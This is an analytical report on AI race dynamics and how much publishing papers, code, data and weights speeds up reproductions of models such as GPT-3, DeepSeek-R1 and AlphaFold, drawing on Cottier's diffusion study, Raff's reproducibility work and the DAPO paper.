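Suppose a company finishes a model in month 6 and plans to test it until month 12 before selling access. Somebody else's release will let a competitor finish an equally good model in month 9, so the company cuts its testing short and launches in month 9 too. The public gets the model three months sooner, but the frontier hasn't moved because the capability has existed since month 6. The frontier would move if the company also finished its next model sooner, perhaps by transferring people from testing to training. But a shrinking lead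 could delay the next model if investors expected to earn less from it. Developers may also hurry for reasons other than profit. A developer that prefers slower progress in general might still release a new open model early because a competitor's has overtaken its own.

*Racing to the Precipice*, a 2013 report by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, models how a race affects safety. Each of *n* teams has a capability *c*, drawn at random between 0 and *μ*, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 and 1. The team with the highest *c* − *s* wins, so choosing more safety makes a team less likely to win. The winner's AI succeeds with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster. Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and another team's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* measures the enmity between teams. Armstrong and colleagues then look for the Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in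 which no team would gain by changing only its own.

The outcome depends on what the teams know about each other's capability. If they know nothing, even about their own, each chooses *s* = *μ*/(*en*), capped at 1 (full safety), so more teams and more enmity both make the race more dangerous. If they know everything, the winner chooses *s* = *Δ*/*e*, also capped at 1, where *Δ* is its lead in capability over the second team. Putting numbers into the paper's formulas for two teams gives these probabilities of disaster.

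| Case | Teams know nothing | Each knows its own capability | Each knows both capabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| *e* = 1, *μ* = 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| *e* = 0.5, *μ* = 0.5 | 50% | 78% | 67% |

In both rows, the outcome is safest when neither team knows its own capability or the other's. If each team knows its own, also learning the other's makes the outcome less safe in the first row, where enmity is high, and safer in the second.

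The information in the model is about how capable the teams are, so it includes benchmark scores but not training code. Released code matters because it makes the teams more equal. With *e* = 1, a release that reduced the leader's known advantage from 0.6 to 0.2 would lower the leader's safety level by the same amount and raise the probability of disaster from 40 to 80 per cent. The model contains no dates, so it implies that AI arrives sooner only if the precautions that teams skip would have taken time.

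The better-placed team always wins in this model, but real research involves luck. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, include luck by setting team *i*'s probability of winning to e^(*mkᵢ*)/(e^(*mkᵢ*) + e^(*mkⱼ*)), where *k* is capability minus safety and *m* is how decisive a small lead is. A lead of 0.2 gives a 55 per cent chance of winning when *m* is 1 and 98 per cent when *m* is 20. They find that public knowledge of capabilities is more dangerous than private knowledge only when *m* is high. Otherwise, public knowledge tends to reduce the danger, because teams that discover they are far apart compete less.

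A high *m* is most likely late in a race, when the remaining steps are clear. Emery-Xu and colleagues give the atomic bomb as an example. Physicists in rival countries published important results on nuclear fission while it was still doubtful that a bomb could be built, but American scientists began to conceal theirs around 1940, when a bomb looked more achievable.

Helping the team that is behind doesn't always increase the danger. *Safety Not Guaranteed* models competition between states. In its model, a very hostile state that is slightly behind will use a risky technology to gain an advantage, and the shared risk falls if it catches up. *The IAEA Solution* describes a bargain in which the leader shares discoveries and the laggard agrees not to pursue one kind of technology. If the leader published the discoveries instead, the laggard would get the same knowledge without having to agree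 to this.

### Whether faster is better

People who welcome acceleration point to what AI could do for medicine, science and the economy. Bostrom noted in 2016 that road accidents killed an estimated 1.2 million people a year, and that automated driving might eventually prevent many of these deaths. Air Street Press, a technology investor's publication, argued in about 2024 that control by a few companies would mean slower progress, less reliable systems and fewer new businesses, and that restricting open source would have an "unforgivable opportunity cost". According to a revised version of the paper by Xu and colleagues, a coalition of model developers, cloud companies and open-source organisations defended open weights in July 2026, arguing that they strengthen competition and keep customers from depending on one supplier.

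The best reply is that many of these benefits come from access to models and don't require faster progress at the frontier. A customer can stop depending on a supplier by using a model a year behind the best, if it is good enough for the job. Someone who wanted to slow frontier progress could therefore accept much of the coalition's case. This reply is weaker for medicine and science, where a better model might solve problems that existing ones can't.

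Those who see acceleration as a drawback worry that it leaves less time to make powerful AI safe. Bostrom adds that safety researchers already share most of their work, so greater openness would speed up safety work less than other AI work. But he is more concerned about a close race between developers. If a safety method took six months to add to a finished system, a developer with a year's lead could add it and stay ahead, while one with a month's lead might have to let a less careful competitor go first.

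Supporters of openness answer that outsiders need access to a system to examine it. Air Street Press credits open models with several advances in safety research. Bostrom points out that outsiders can use the same access to make models more capable, but he thinks their work might help safety more. Developers can more easily fool themselves about whether a system is safe than about whether it works, and outsiders have less to gain commercially from ignoring a danger.

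Part of this disagreement is about whose interests count. Almost 1 per cent of the world's population dies each year, so if advanced AI could greatly extend life, even a short delay would do great harm to people alive now. Someone who gives future generations equal weight will care much more about whether humanity survives the transition to advanced AI than about when it happens. Bostrom notes that speed could help even on that view if advanced AI arrived in time to prevent another catastrophe, such as an engineered pandemic.

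Reproductions can also widen access to dangerous capabilities, even when they don't advance the frontier. Pilz and colleagues expect the largest developers to discover most dangerous capabilities first, which gives society a limited time to prepare before others can build the same thing. For instance, the leaders' better models could be used to find and repair weaknesses in software. They therefore advise developers to be cautious about speeding up the spread. The extra months are useful even if falling costs will eventually spread the capability anyway. Air Street Press cited a RAND study in which language models were no better than search engines at helping to plan a biological attack, but the study tested the models of the time and can't settle the question for the far more capable ones of 2026.

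Secrecy is also dangerous, because it could leave a small group in sole control of a very powerful technology. Bostrom accepts that openness makes this less likely, but worries that it would also increase the number of parties who must agree in order to prevent a disaster. He considers a compromise in which developers publish while advanced AI is still far off and stop when it is close. Anything they published early would probably have spread by then even if they had kept it secret, so publishing it would do little to make the final race closer. But if developers can stop publishing whenever they choose, their openness today doesn't guarantee that they will share the most powerful systems later.

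## A reconstructed case of GPT-3 and its reproductions

In May 2020 OpenAI announced GPT-3, which had 175 billion parameters, more than a hundred times as many as GPT-2. OpenAI's paper gave the architecture and hyperparameters and described the training process, but the company did not release the training code, the training data or the weights. A group that wanted its own GPT-3 therefore had to find or work out the rest.

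Rethink Priorities' *Understanding the diffusion of large language models* is the most direct attempt to estimate how much time such groups saved because of the published parts and lost because of the missing ones. Ben Cottier did the research for the think tank, mostly between April and August 2022. He studied nine models, including GPT-3, and recorded in a database what each developer had published and each model's probable cost. He also interviewed or wrote to about 30 people, about 17 of whom had worked on large language models. Most of his results come with a 90 per cent interval, a range that he is 90 per cent sure contains the true value.

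All nine developers had published their architecture and hyperparameters. Only four had released training code, and only one had released its whole training dataset.

### The reproductions

EleutherAI was a group of volunteers who came together online in July 2020 to make a public replica of GPT-3. Phang, Bradley and colleagues (2022) report in *EleutherAI* that most of the early members were software engineers, hobbyists and researchers from other fields. They were unpaid, and some lost interest or delivered their part of a project late.

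OpenAI kept GPT-3's training data secret, so the volunteers assembled their own. Their dataset, The Pile, contains more than 825 gibibytes of text from 22 sources, including medical papers, court opinions, patents, program code, film subtitles and emails from the energy company Enron. OpenAI's paper still influenced The Pile, which repeats its better sources because GPT-3's training data did the same (Black, Biderman and colleagues, 2022, *GPT-NeoX-20B*). The volunteers had no funding for this work, and just removing duplicates from the web pages took several days of computing.

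In February 2022, EleutherAI released its largest model, GPT-NeoX-20B, which has 20 billion parameters, about a ninth as many as GPT-3. The team built its training code on Nvidia's Megatron and Microsoft's DeepSpeed, both public. Searching for hyperparameters at this size was impractical, so the team used GPT-3's batch size and chose a learning rate between those of OpenAI's 13-billion and 175-billion-parameter models. Black and colleagues think these values were almost certainly not the best for their model, which had a different architecture, tokenizer and dataset. The borrowed settings saved time but probably made the model somewhat worse, and an estimate in weeks does not include that loss in quality.

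Meta had much more money and staff. *OPT* (Zhang, Roller and colleagues, 2022) describes a family of models that Meta built to match GPT-3. The largest, OPT-175B, also has 175 billion parameters. Meta mostly used GPT-3's hyperparameters, partly to reduce the risk of unstable training, and took its initial settings from Megatron. It also used parts of The Pile, but first had to remove many duplicates, and it dropped some sources that had made training less stable in tests on a 1.3-billion-parameter model.

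Even with the copied hyperparameters, the model's prediction error repeatedly shot up, and the team had to lower the learning rate and restart from an earlier checkpoint. Hardware failures forced at least 35 manual restarts in two months. During the run, the team sped up training by switching to a newer version of Megatron, which was developed outside the team.

In May 2022 Meta released the training code for OPT-175B and let researchers apply for the weights. It also published the team's 114-page logbook so that others could "more easily build on our work" (Meta AI, *Democratizing access to large-scale language models with OPT-175B*). Connor Leahy, a founder of EleutherAI, told IEEE Spectrum that he knew of no earlier release of such a logbook, but that a model available only on request was not truly open.

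BLOOM, the open model that Hugging Face's collaboration finished in 2022, is less of a copy of GPT-3. It has 176 billion parameters but covers many languages, and its developers took their hyperparameters partly from GPT-3 and partly from their own experiments. During training, DeepMind published new scaling laws, formulas that relate a model's performance to its size and the amount of text it trains on. The formulas implied that developers had been training large models on too little text. In response, the BLOOM team trained its large models on another 25 billion tokens, according to *BLOOM* (2022). DeepMind's publication probably improved the model and made it take longer.

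### The estimates

Cottier's main estimates concern three items. OpenAI had published the hyperparameters, so the first two rows of the table give savings he thinks actually occurred. The other rows give the time groups lost because something was missing.

| Item | Project | Time or cost saved, or lost | 90 per cent interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hyperparameters (public) | A reproduction of GPT-3 | 8% of compute, or $440,000 | 1–20%, or $68,000–$1.6 million |
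| Hyperparameters (public) | GPT-NeoX-20B | 2 weeks | 0–6 weeks |
| GPT-3's training code (secret) | GPT-NeoX-20B | 2 months | 1–6 months |
| GPT-3's training code (secret) | OPT-175B | 2 weeks | 1–6 weeks |
| Large datasets and the code to prepare them (lacking) | GPT-NeoX-20B | 4 weeks | 1–10 weeks |

Cottier thinks GPT-3's code would have helped EleutherAI more than Meta because Meta had more engineers and experience. Both groups already had Megatron, so his figures measure what OpenAI's code would have added to good public software. OpenAI's code would have helped them more without Megatron, though he doesn't estimate how much. Sid Black, who led the GPT-NeoX work, told him that Megatron and DeepSpeed were frustrating and slow to adapt, but he was glad to have them.

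The 8 per cent is small compared with other changes in cost. Cottier estimates that all the computing for GPT-3, including experiments and failed runs, cost $49 million ($15 million to $130 million), compared with $6 million ($4 million to $10 million) for OPT-175B. Most of the difference comes from newer chips, which could be up to six times as efficient. He also calculates that DeepMind's new scaling laws reduced the compute needed for a model as good as GPT-3 by a factor of about three. A group that waited two years would therefore have saved far more than it could have by using the published hyperparameters.

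### Where the 8 per cent and the two months come from

To get the 8 per cent, Cottier began with his own guess that the search for hyperparameters takes up 35 per cent of a project's computing (10 to 80 per cent). A researcher who had trained large models at a company told him it was perhaps 10 per cent, and certainly between 1 and 30. Cottier gave this answer three times the weight of his own:

(3 × 10 + 35) / 4 ≈ 16 per cent

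If OpenAI had kept its values secret, a group could still have started from the values published for similar models. These would probably have been further from the best values, so the group would have needed more tests, though fewer than if it had started from nothing. Cottier therefore halved the 16 per cent to 8. Eight per cent of OPT-175B's $6 million is $480,000, and his simulation, which combined the two ranges, gave $440,000.

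The result depends heavily on judgement. Cottier would have arrived at 11 per cent if he had given his own guess and the researcher's equal weight, and at 5 per cent if he had used only the researcher's. The halving is also a guess. But the 16 per cent is at least plausible. When Hugging Face later published its computing figures for SmolLM3, test runs made up 26 per cent of the total, and those tests also covered the data mixture and the architecture.

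The estimate of two months for GPT-NeoX-20B has even less evidence behind it. EleutherAI's volunteers opened the repository for their training code in December 2020 and worked on it regularly until the release in February 2022, about 14 months later. Cottier reasoned that having GPT-3's code would have saved a group trying to copy GPT-3 a significant part of this time, and that the saving must be more than a month. He also allowed for the time EleutherAI would still have needed to adapt the code to its own machines.

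Most of EleutherAI's contributors worked on the project far less than full time. If they averaged one day a week, two months would be only about nine working days each. Part of the gap between the two months EleutherAI gained and the two weeks Meta gained may therefore reflect hours worked rather than skill. A full-time team as inexperienced as EleutherAI might have gained much less than two months.

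### How large the savings were

A saving of two weeks is a larger share of a short project than of a long one, so the next table divides Cottier's estimates by the length of each project. The lengths used are 14 months for GPT-NeoX-20B and 11 weeks for OPT-175B, the period that Meta's logbook covers.

| Item | Project | Share of project length | 90 per cent interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training code | GPT-NeoX-20B | 14% | 7–43% |
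| Data and data code | GPT-NeoX-20B | 7% | 2–16% |
| Hyperparameters | GPT-NeoX-20B | 3% | 0–10% |
| Training code | OPT-175B | 18% | 9–55% |

By this measure, the code would have helped the two groups about equally, but the upper end of the range for OPT-175B is hard to believe. *OPT 175B*, a web page on the training run, dates it from 5 November 2021 to 6 January 2022, or 63 days. The logbook covers 78 days, so it records only about 15 days of preparation, which is close to the two weeks that Cottier thinks the code would have saved.

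To save more than that, GPT-3's code would have had to shorten the run itself. It could have done so, because the chips did useful work only 52 to 59 per cent of the time, so the team lost 23 to 30 days. But OpenAI's code could not have prevented hardware failures. To save six weeks, it would have had to eliminate nearly all the preparation and nearly all the lost time. A six-week saving makes sense only if Meta had already spent several weeks on its code before the logbook began. In that case, the project took longer than 11 weeks, and the saving was less than 55 per cent of it.

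EleutherAI might have saved more time on GPT-NeoX-20B. At the training speed Black and colleagues report, the final run needed at least seven weeks, so up to a year of the 14 months was spent on other things. Some of that year may have been spent waiting for chips. EleutherAI got free computing from CoreWeave, a cloud company that wanted its hardware tested, and Cottier says limited access to chips prevented the group from reproducing GPT-3 at full size. If the code was ready before enough chips were available, having it two months earlier would not have led to an earlier release.

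The four weeks for data raise a similar problem. The volunteers finished The Pile around when they opened the code repository, more than a year before they released the model, so nobody was waiting for data during that year. A ready-made dataset would still quite likely have helped by letting them start the code sooner, since seven of The Pile's twelve authors also worked on GPT-NeoX-20B. If so, the data and the code came one after the other, and publishing both would have saved about three months.

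### What GPT-3 changed at the leading companies

Google and DeepMind already had the engineers, chips and data to train a model of GPT-3's size. Cottier thinks they hadn't trained one because they didn't know how useful it would be. His best guess is that GPT-3 brought forward their work on larger language models by six months (1 to 18 months). He thinks access to GPT-3's code would have saved Meta far less time.

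Cottier started by estimating how much earlier GPT-3 appeared than experts would have expected. The average trend in training compute implied that a model of this size would appear about 25 months later, and the upper edge of the trend implied about 2 months later. A researcher's remark suggested 12 months. Cottier weighted these figures at 30, 50 and 20 per cent, which gives 11 months (5 to 17). He then lowered the estimate to 6 months, partly because a former Google engineer told him that GPT-3 was impressive engineering but not a surprise.

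Geoffrey Irving, a DeepMind researcher, told Cottier that his colleagues had begun building larger language models before GPT-3 came out, but that GPT-3 "did add an organizational push". DeepMind finished Gopher, a better model with 280 billion parameters, in December 2020, seven months after the GPT-3 paper. GPT-3 probably sped up this work, but Irving's account doesn't show when Gopher would otherwise have been ready.

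It is also unclear how much of the effect came from the paper. Google searches for GPT-3 stayed at 1 or 2 per cent of their eventual peak for six weeks after OpenAI published the paper. They rose sharply in July 2020, when people with access to the model began posting examples of it writing working software. Researchers at rival companies read papers and may not have needed the publicity. But if OpenAI had sold access without publishing a paper, they would still have had much of the same evidence.

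By contrast, Cottier is 90 per cent confident that code released a year or more after a model speeds up the next models from the top developers by no more than a month, because these developers already have private code that does the same job. He makes an exception for code with a large efficiency gain that they have not found, but he found no clear case of this. He expects the weights of OPT-175B and BLOOM to bring forward better performance on practical tasks by about half a month (0 to 2 months), because more people can experiment with prompts and fine-tuning. He expects them to make little difference to the abilities that come from larger training runs.

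If the knowledge that GPT-3 worked was so important, OpenAI could have slowed its rivals by announcing it later, and it may have done so to some extent. Cottier's best guess is that GPT-3 finished training in October 2019, seven months before the paper was published. He allows three months for testing and writing, which leaves a delay of four months. A senior OpenAI employee told the researcher Toby Shevlane that the company had delayed the paper partly out of concern about advanced AI, but added that a few months hardly counted.

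DeepMind waited longer with Gopher, publishing the paper in December 2021, a year after training ended. Subtracting the same allowance of three months leaves a delay of nine months. Meta started training OPT-175B a month before the paper came out, so it could not have used the paper to plan the run. If DeepMind had published in March 2021, Meta and EleutherAI would both have had most of a year to learn from the paper. Cottier believes the delays in publishing GPT-3 and Gopher significantly slowed the spread of such models, but he does not estimate by how much.

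### How far the estimates can be trusted

These are one person's judgements. Cottier had about 500 hours of experience with deep learning research, and he writes that many of his conclusions rest on logical argument and intuition rather than hard evidence. About 14 outside professionals commented on the summaries, but they worked in AI governance, and he does not report that any engineer from EleutherAI or Meta checked the time savings. In the detailed part of the study, he estimates that GPT-3's hyperparameters saved EleutherAI two weeks, but in the summary for Rethink Priorities he gives one month (zero to three months). Each figure lies within the other's interval, so the difference is harmless, but it shows that the evidence supports only a rough estimate.

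Cottier also hopes that AI will spread more slowly, because he thinks this would reduce the risk of a catastrophe. That view might incline him to exaggerate the effect of publishing, but his estimates for code and data are modest, and he concludes that the cost of computing held groups back more than any lack of knowledge.

The sample is small and may be unusual. Only two of the nine projects have estimates for code, and all nine are language models from the same few years. Small developers matched DALL-E 2, OpenAI's 2022 image generator, much faster than anyone matched GPT-3. Cottier attributes this partly to compute, since Stable Diffusion, a rival image generator, needed only about a sixth as much as GPT-3. When training needs less compute, missing knowledge may cause a larger share of the delay, so publishing code could save a larger share of the time.

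The study's results also depend on what counts as a reproduction. Cottier counted OPT-175B as a success because it scored only about 2 per cent worse than GPT-3 on 14 tests, which put the first open reproduction 23 months after the original. Zhang and colleagues, who developed OPT-175B, report that it matched GPT-3 on most tasks but tended to fall behind when the models were first given a few worked examples. After publishing the study, Cottier said that he would probably not have called OPT-175B a success if he had been starting again, and in January 2023 he wrote that both it and BLOOM were very likely significantly worse than GPT-3 overall. If so, reproducing GPT-3 took longer than 23 months, and saving two weeks on OPT-175B would not have meant producing a true equivalent two weeks sooner.

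Someone may also have reproduced GPT-3 without announcing it. Several of the people who built GPT-3 left OpenAI to found Anthropic in 2021. They already knew how to train a similar model, so they could have done it there without relying on any publication. Cottier's database contains only models that developers made public, so it can't show how often a group learned the method by hiring someone who knew it.

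Cottier attributes EleutherAI's failure to produce a model of GPT-3's size first to a shortage of chips and second to a lack of expertise. Another possible explanation is that EleutherAI could have trained a 175-billion-parameter model and chose not to, in which case its smaller model is evidence of the group's priorities and says very little about how hard GPT-3 was to reproduce. Black's own estimate was a 40 to 50 per cent chance that the team had the necessary skill and lacked only the chips. Cottier thought this too high, because the team had never had to deal with the problems of a full-size run, but still gave it a better than one in five chance of success by February 2022 if it had had the chips from the start. This disagreement matters more for the claim that only rich companies could reproduce GPT-3 than for the estimates of time saved, which concern the 20-billion-parameter model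 that EleutherAI did build.

### Cottier's predictions in 2026

Cottier was 70 per cent confident that the top three developers, then Google, DeepMind and OpenAI, would publish less in every later year than they had in 2022. The evidence so far mostly supports his prediction, including OpenAI's near-silence about GPT-4, the lack of basic facts about Google's and OpenAI's models in the 2025 transparency index, and the reported embargo at Google DeepMind. Google and DeepMind have since merged their AI teams, so the three developers are now two.

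He also expected other developers to keep releasing open models in reaction to this secrecy for at least five years, and they have done so for nearly four. Olmo 3, Apertus and K2-V2 are more open than OPT-175B was, since their developers published the data as well as the code. Meta and EleutherAI gave researchers' access as their main reason for openness, while the coalition that defended open weights in July 2026 also gave commercial reasons. Meta, which Cottier named as a developer that might keep up with the leaders and share its models, issued no technical report for Llama 4.

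However, he thought it more likely than not that such open releases would become much rarer after 2027, either because the leaders would be too far ahead for anyone to copy or because the developers who could copy them would decide that publishing had become too dangerous.

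## Timed reproductions with and without published recipes

Cottier had to estimate how long projects would have taken under conditions that never arose. Another approach is to record how long reproductions actually take and see whether groups with more published material to work from finish sooner.

### One researcher's record of 255 papers

Between 2012 and 2017, Edward Raff, a machine learning researcher at the consulting firm Booz Allen Hamilton, tried to reimplement the methods of 255 papers, the oldest from 1984. He succeeded with 162 (Raff 2019, *A Step Toward Quantifying Independently Reproducible Machine Learning Research*). He counted a paper as reproduced if code he had written himself confirmed at least three quarters of its claims. Because he wanted to know whether the paper alone was enough, he excluded any paper if he had seen its authors' code before succeeding.

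Raff succeeded significantly more often with papers that listed their hyperparameters, but the best single predictor of success was whether an author replied to his email. He emailed authors about 50 papers and reproduced 22 of the 26 for which he got a reply, compared with 1 of the other 24. A reply can supply a missing detail, so emailing the author may be the next-best option for a small project. Raff adds that a reply may also have encouraged him to keep trying. He recalls that his failures came mostly from unclear descriptions and from steps or settings that the paper left out, and working code would have contained most of this information.

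His results are a poor guide to large language models, which all need a computing cluster. He had access to a cluster but never managed to reproduce a paper that needed one.

In a second study, *Research Reproducibility as a Survival Analysis* (2021), Raff worked out how long the successful reproductions took. He had times for 90 of the 162 papers, with starting dates from his reference software and finishing dates from the history of his code on GitHub. The median was 53.5 days, but the mean was 218.8 because some papers took years. These are calendar days, so they include time when he was working on other papers or had put one aside.

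Survival analysis, which medical researchers use to study how long patients live, can use incomplete cases. A patient who is still alive when a study ends has lived at least that long, and a paper that Raff gave up on would have taken at least the time he had already spent to reproduce. He had no record of that time for his 93 failures, so he assigned each the mean of 218.8 days. Using the median instead gave similar results.

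The central quantity is the hazard, the rate at which an event occurs among cases where it hasn't occurred yet. Here the event is a successful reproduction, so a high hazard is good. Raff's simpler model, named after the statistician David Cox, has the form

λ(*t*) = λ₀(*t*) · e^(*βx*)

where λ₀(*t*) is the baseline hazard after *t* days, *x* is 1 if the paper has some feature and 0 if it doesn't, and *β* measures the feature's effect. Having the feature multiplies the hazard by e^*β*, the hazard ratio. For excellent readability, *β* is 1.49 and the ratio is 4.46. If Raff had a 1 per cent chance of finishing an otherwise similar paper on any given day, he would have a chance of about 4.5 per cent with an excellently readable one, and the average wait would fall from 100 days to about 22. He describes the ratio as a 4.46-fold reduction in time, which is exact only if the hazard stays constant.

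The ratio for readability is also partly circular. Raff rated a paper "excellent" if he could write a full implementation after one reading, and "low" if he needed six or more. A paper that needs fewer readings will usually take less time to reproduce, regardless of how well it is written.

For papers with released code, the hazard ratio was 1.52. Its standard error implies a 95 per cent range of roughly 0.8 to 2.8, so the data are compatible with a large benefit or none (*p* = 0.18). Even a precise figure wouldn't measure how much time code saves, because Raff never used the code. He suspects that he worked harder on these papers because the existence of code made him more confident that the results were real. His exclusion rule may also have contributed. If he got stuck on a paper and looked at its code, he excluded that paper, but hard papers without code stayed in the sample. The remaining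 papers with code would therefore be easier than average.

### OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek-R1

More recent cases involve much larger models, but usually only the dates and test scores are public. In September 2024 OpenAI released a preview of o1, a model that writes out a long chain of reasoning before it answers. OpenAI published o1's scores and said it had used reinforcement learning, but gave no recipe and hid the model's full reasoning from users. About four months later, on 20 January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek released DeepSeek-R1, whose performance was comparable to o1's, according to *Brief analysis of DeepSeek R1 and its implications for Generative AI* (2025).

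An announcement was therefore enough for at least one strong group. But DeepSeek had a head start. In February 2024, seven months before the preview of o1, it had published GRPO, the reinforcement learning method it later used for R1. It also had its own large base model, DeepSeek-V3. OpenAI's success may have persuaded DeepSeek to put more people and chips into this work, as GPT-3 seems to have done at DeepMind, but DeepSeek might have produced a similar model in 2025 anyway. Alibaba also released a reasoning model before the end of 2024.

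DeepSeek was more open than OpenAI. It published a paper on its method and released the weights under a licence that lets anyone use and modify them, but it did not release the training code or data. Other groups then took two routes, one relying on the weights and the other on the paper.

### Copying R1 from its outputs

DeepSeek had also trained several smaller models on R1's answers, starting from Alibaba's open-weight Qwen models. It did not publish the 800,000 examples it used, but anyone with R1's weights could generate new ones. *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* (Zhang, Deng and colleagues, 2025) surveys the projects that did so. Most collected mathematics or programming problems, had R1 write solutions and kept those with correct answers.

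Hugging Face's Open-R1 project generated two to four solutions to each of 220,000 mathematics problems. A program checked most of the answers, and another language model judged 12 per cent of them. Light-R1 started with a million problems and kept about 76,000 that a small model usually failed to solve. It then added a second stage of training on about 3,000 especially hard problems, chosen with the help of one of DeepSeek's small models.

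The usual test was the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), which has 30 problems for strong high-school students. DeepSeek's 32-billion-parameter model scored 72.6 per cent. Light-R1 scored 73.0 with a model of the same size, and AM, a project with 1.4 million training examples, scored 72.7. These scores are effectively equal, since they differ by less than the value of one problem. Outsiders had matched DeepSeek's small model in competition mathematics within about a hundred days, without DeepSeek's training data.

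This suggests that withholding a dataset achieves little when the model that generated it is freely available. Generating a similar dataset with o1 would have been much harder, because OpenAI hid the reasoning that a smaller model would have needed to imitate.

The match is narrower than it looks because Light-R1 trained only on mathematics, while a quarter of DeepSeek's examples covered other work, such as writing and role-play. Some projects may also have trained on the test questions by accident. Zhang and colleagues found that only two projects in the survey, Light-R1 and LIMO, mentioned a proper check for this in their reports. The Light-R1 team found that several other datasets, including Open-R1's, contained questions from MATH500, another common test. The projects also weren't independent, since many took their problems from the same public collection.

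### Rebuilding R1's reinforcement learning

Reproducing the reinforcement learning that had given R1 its abilities was harder. *DAPO* (2025), by a team from ByteDance, Tsinghua University and the University of Hong Kong, shows what this team needed to add to the method described in DeepSeek's paper. In a smaller experiment, DeepSeek had applied its method directly to Qwen's 32-billion-parameter base model and reported a score of 47 on AIME. When the DAPO team ran GRPO on the same base model, the result was only 30.

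In GRPO, the model writes several answers to the same question (16 in this case) and a program gives each one a reward *r*, here 1 if it is correct and −1 if it is wrong. The method then compares each answer with the rest of its group:

*Aᵢ* = (*rᵢ* − mean of *r*) / (standard deviation of *r*)

Training makes answers with a positive *A* more likely and those with a negative *A* less likely. If 4 of the 16 answers are correct, the mean reward is −0.5 and the standard deviation is about 0.87, so each correct answer has an *A* of about 1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. A correct answer to a hard question therefore has a large effect.

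The team found several faults in this basic version and corrected them one after another.

| Version | AIME 2024 score |
|---|---|
| GRPO alone | 30 |
| + ignore answers cut off for length | 36 |
| + allow unlikely words to become likely faster | 38 |
| + penalise very long answers gradually | 41 |
| + count every token equally | 42 |
| + skip questions that are all right or all wrong | 50 |
| DeepSeek's own experiment | 47 |

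The first correction changed how training handled answers that ran past the maximum length. GRPO had counted them as failures, which penalized sound reasoning just for being unfinished. The team first excluded these answers from training, and later added a penalty that starts at 16,384 tokens and rises steadily until 20,480.

Another fault made the model's answers too similar. GRPO limits how far a single update can raise the probability of a token, usually to 1.2 times its old value. This hardly restricts a token with a probability of 0.9, but one with a probability of 0.01 can rise only to 0.012. Training therefore kept reinforcing the tokens the model already favored, and the model stopped exploring others. The team raised the limit to 1.28.

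GRPO also gave each answer the same total weight, so a token in a long answer counted for less than one in a short answer. Counting every token equally added only one point but made training more stable. When the model gets a question right every time or wrong every time, all the rewards in the group are the same, so every *A* is zero and the model learns nothing from that question. As the last correction, the team discarded these questions and drew new ones until the batch was full.

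It added the corrections in a fixed order, so the eight points for the last one don't measure its separate value. That correction might have added more or less if it had come first.

The team infers that DeepSeek's paper may have left out critical details, and notes that other groups had similar trouble reproducing its results. This is plausible, but a score of 50 doesn't show that DeepSeek used the same corrections. The team also had to assemble its own 17,000 training problems, and differences in data or settings may have caused some of the original 17-point gap.

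*DAPO* appeared on 17 March 2025, eight weeks after R1. If the team started only when R1 came out, a complete recipe could have saved it less than eight weeks, because the team would still have had to run the training. The search for the missing details also produced new techniques, and the final version beat DeepSeek's score in half as many training steps. It didn't necessarily use half the computing, since discarding questions means generating more answers per step. The team then published its code and data, so the next group could start from there.

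A group that only wanted a good small model had less use for a reinforcement learning recipe, because imitating R1's answers gave a 32-billion-parameter model a score of about 73, while reinforcement learning on a base model of the same size gave about 50. But imitation requires a better model to imitate, so it helps followers catch up and can't by itself take anyone past the leader. The reinforcement learning recipe is more relevant to the frontier, because a leading developer could apply it to its own best model.

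### AlphaFold and its reproductions

DeepMind provides two similar cases in biology, with different amounts of disclosure. The first is AlphaFold 2, which predicts a protein's three-dimensional shape from its amino acid sequence. It won an international prediction contest by a wide margin in November 2020, where DeepMind described the method only in outline. By June 2021, a group at the University of Washington had used that outline and its own ideas to build RoseTTAFold, which performed almost as well as AlphaFold 2.

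In July 2021 DeepMind published a detailed paper on AlphaFold 2, along with the weights and the code for running the model, but not the code for training it. An academic collaboration wrote its own training code and released OpenFold, a model of about the same accuracy, in June 2022, 11 months after the paper. That seems slow given how much DeepMind had disclosed, but most biologists only wanted predictions, which they could already get from AlphaFold 2. OpenFold was mainly for people who wanted to retrain or change the model.

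AlphaFold 3, which also predicts how proteins bind to other molecules, came out in May 2024. This time DeepMind published a paper with step-by-step descriptions of the algorithms, but neither code nor weights. Scientists could use the model only through a website that limited the number of predictions and barred commercial use. Many objected, and in November 2024 DeepMind released the code and offered the weights to academics on request.

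By then others had nearly caught up. Chai Discovery, an American start-up, released Chai-1 in September 2024. Researchers at MIT released Boltz-1, with its training code, in November, and ByteDance described its own version, Protenix, in January 2025. All three reported accuracy similar to AlphaFold 3's on at least some of the main tests.

So outsiders matched the less open release faster. In this case, secrecy probably gave people a stronger reason to try, though that doesn't mean it speeds up reproduction in general. Drug companies wanted a model they could use commercially, and DeepMind was not offering one. The later groups also knew far more at the start. They could study AlphaFold 2 and reuse parts of OpenFold, as Protenix did, so an earlier open release probably made up for some of what DeepMind withheld in 2024.

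### Comparing the gaps

The table puts these cases beside the two older language models. The gap runs from the original announcement or paper to the reproduction's release.

| Original | What the developer had disclosed | Reproduction | Gap in months |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, February 2019 | Paper and smallest weights | Brown University students, August 2019 | 6 |
| GPT-3, May 2020 | Paper with hyperparameters | OPT-175B, May 2022 | 23 |
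| AlphaFold 2, November 2020 | Outline of the method | RoseTTAFold, June 2021 (close, not equal) | 7 |
| AlphaFold 2, July 2021 | Paper, weights and code for running it | OpenFold, June 2022 | 11 |
| AlphaFold 3, May 2024 | Paper with detailed algorithms | Chai-1, September 2024 | 4 |
| AlphaFold 3, May 2024 | Paper with detailed algorithms | Boltz-1, November 2024 | 6 |
| AlphaFold 3, May 2024 | Paper with detailed algorithms | Protenix, January 2025 | 8 |
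| o1, September 2024 | Scores and a general description | DeepSeek-R1, January 2025 | 4 |
| R1's method on a 32-billion-parameter model, January 2025 | Paper and weights | *DAPO*, March 2025 | 2 |

Gaps were not clearly shorter when more was disclosed. The shortest gap and one of the longest both followed the release of a paper and weights. The tasks differ too much for the comparison to mean much. DeepSeek had to build a model as good as o1, while the DAPO team started from someone else's base model and skipped the most expensive step. GPT-3 took longest to reproduce, largely because few groups could afford the chips.

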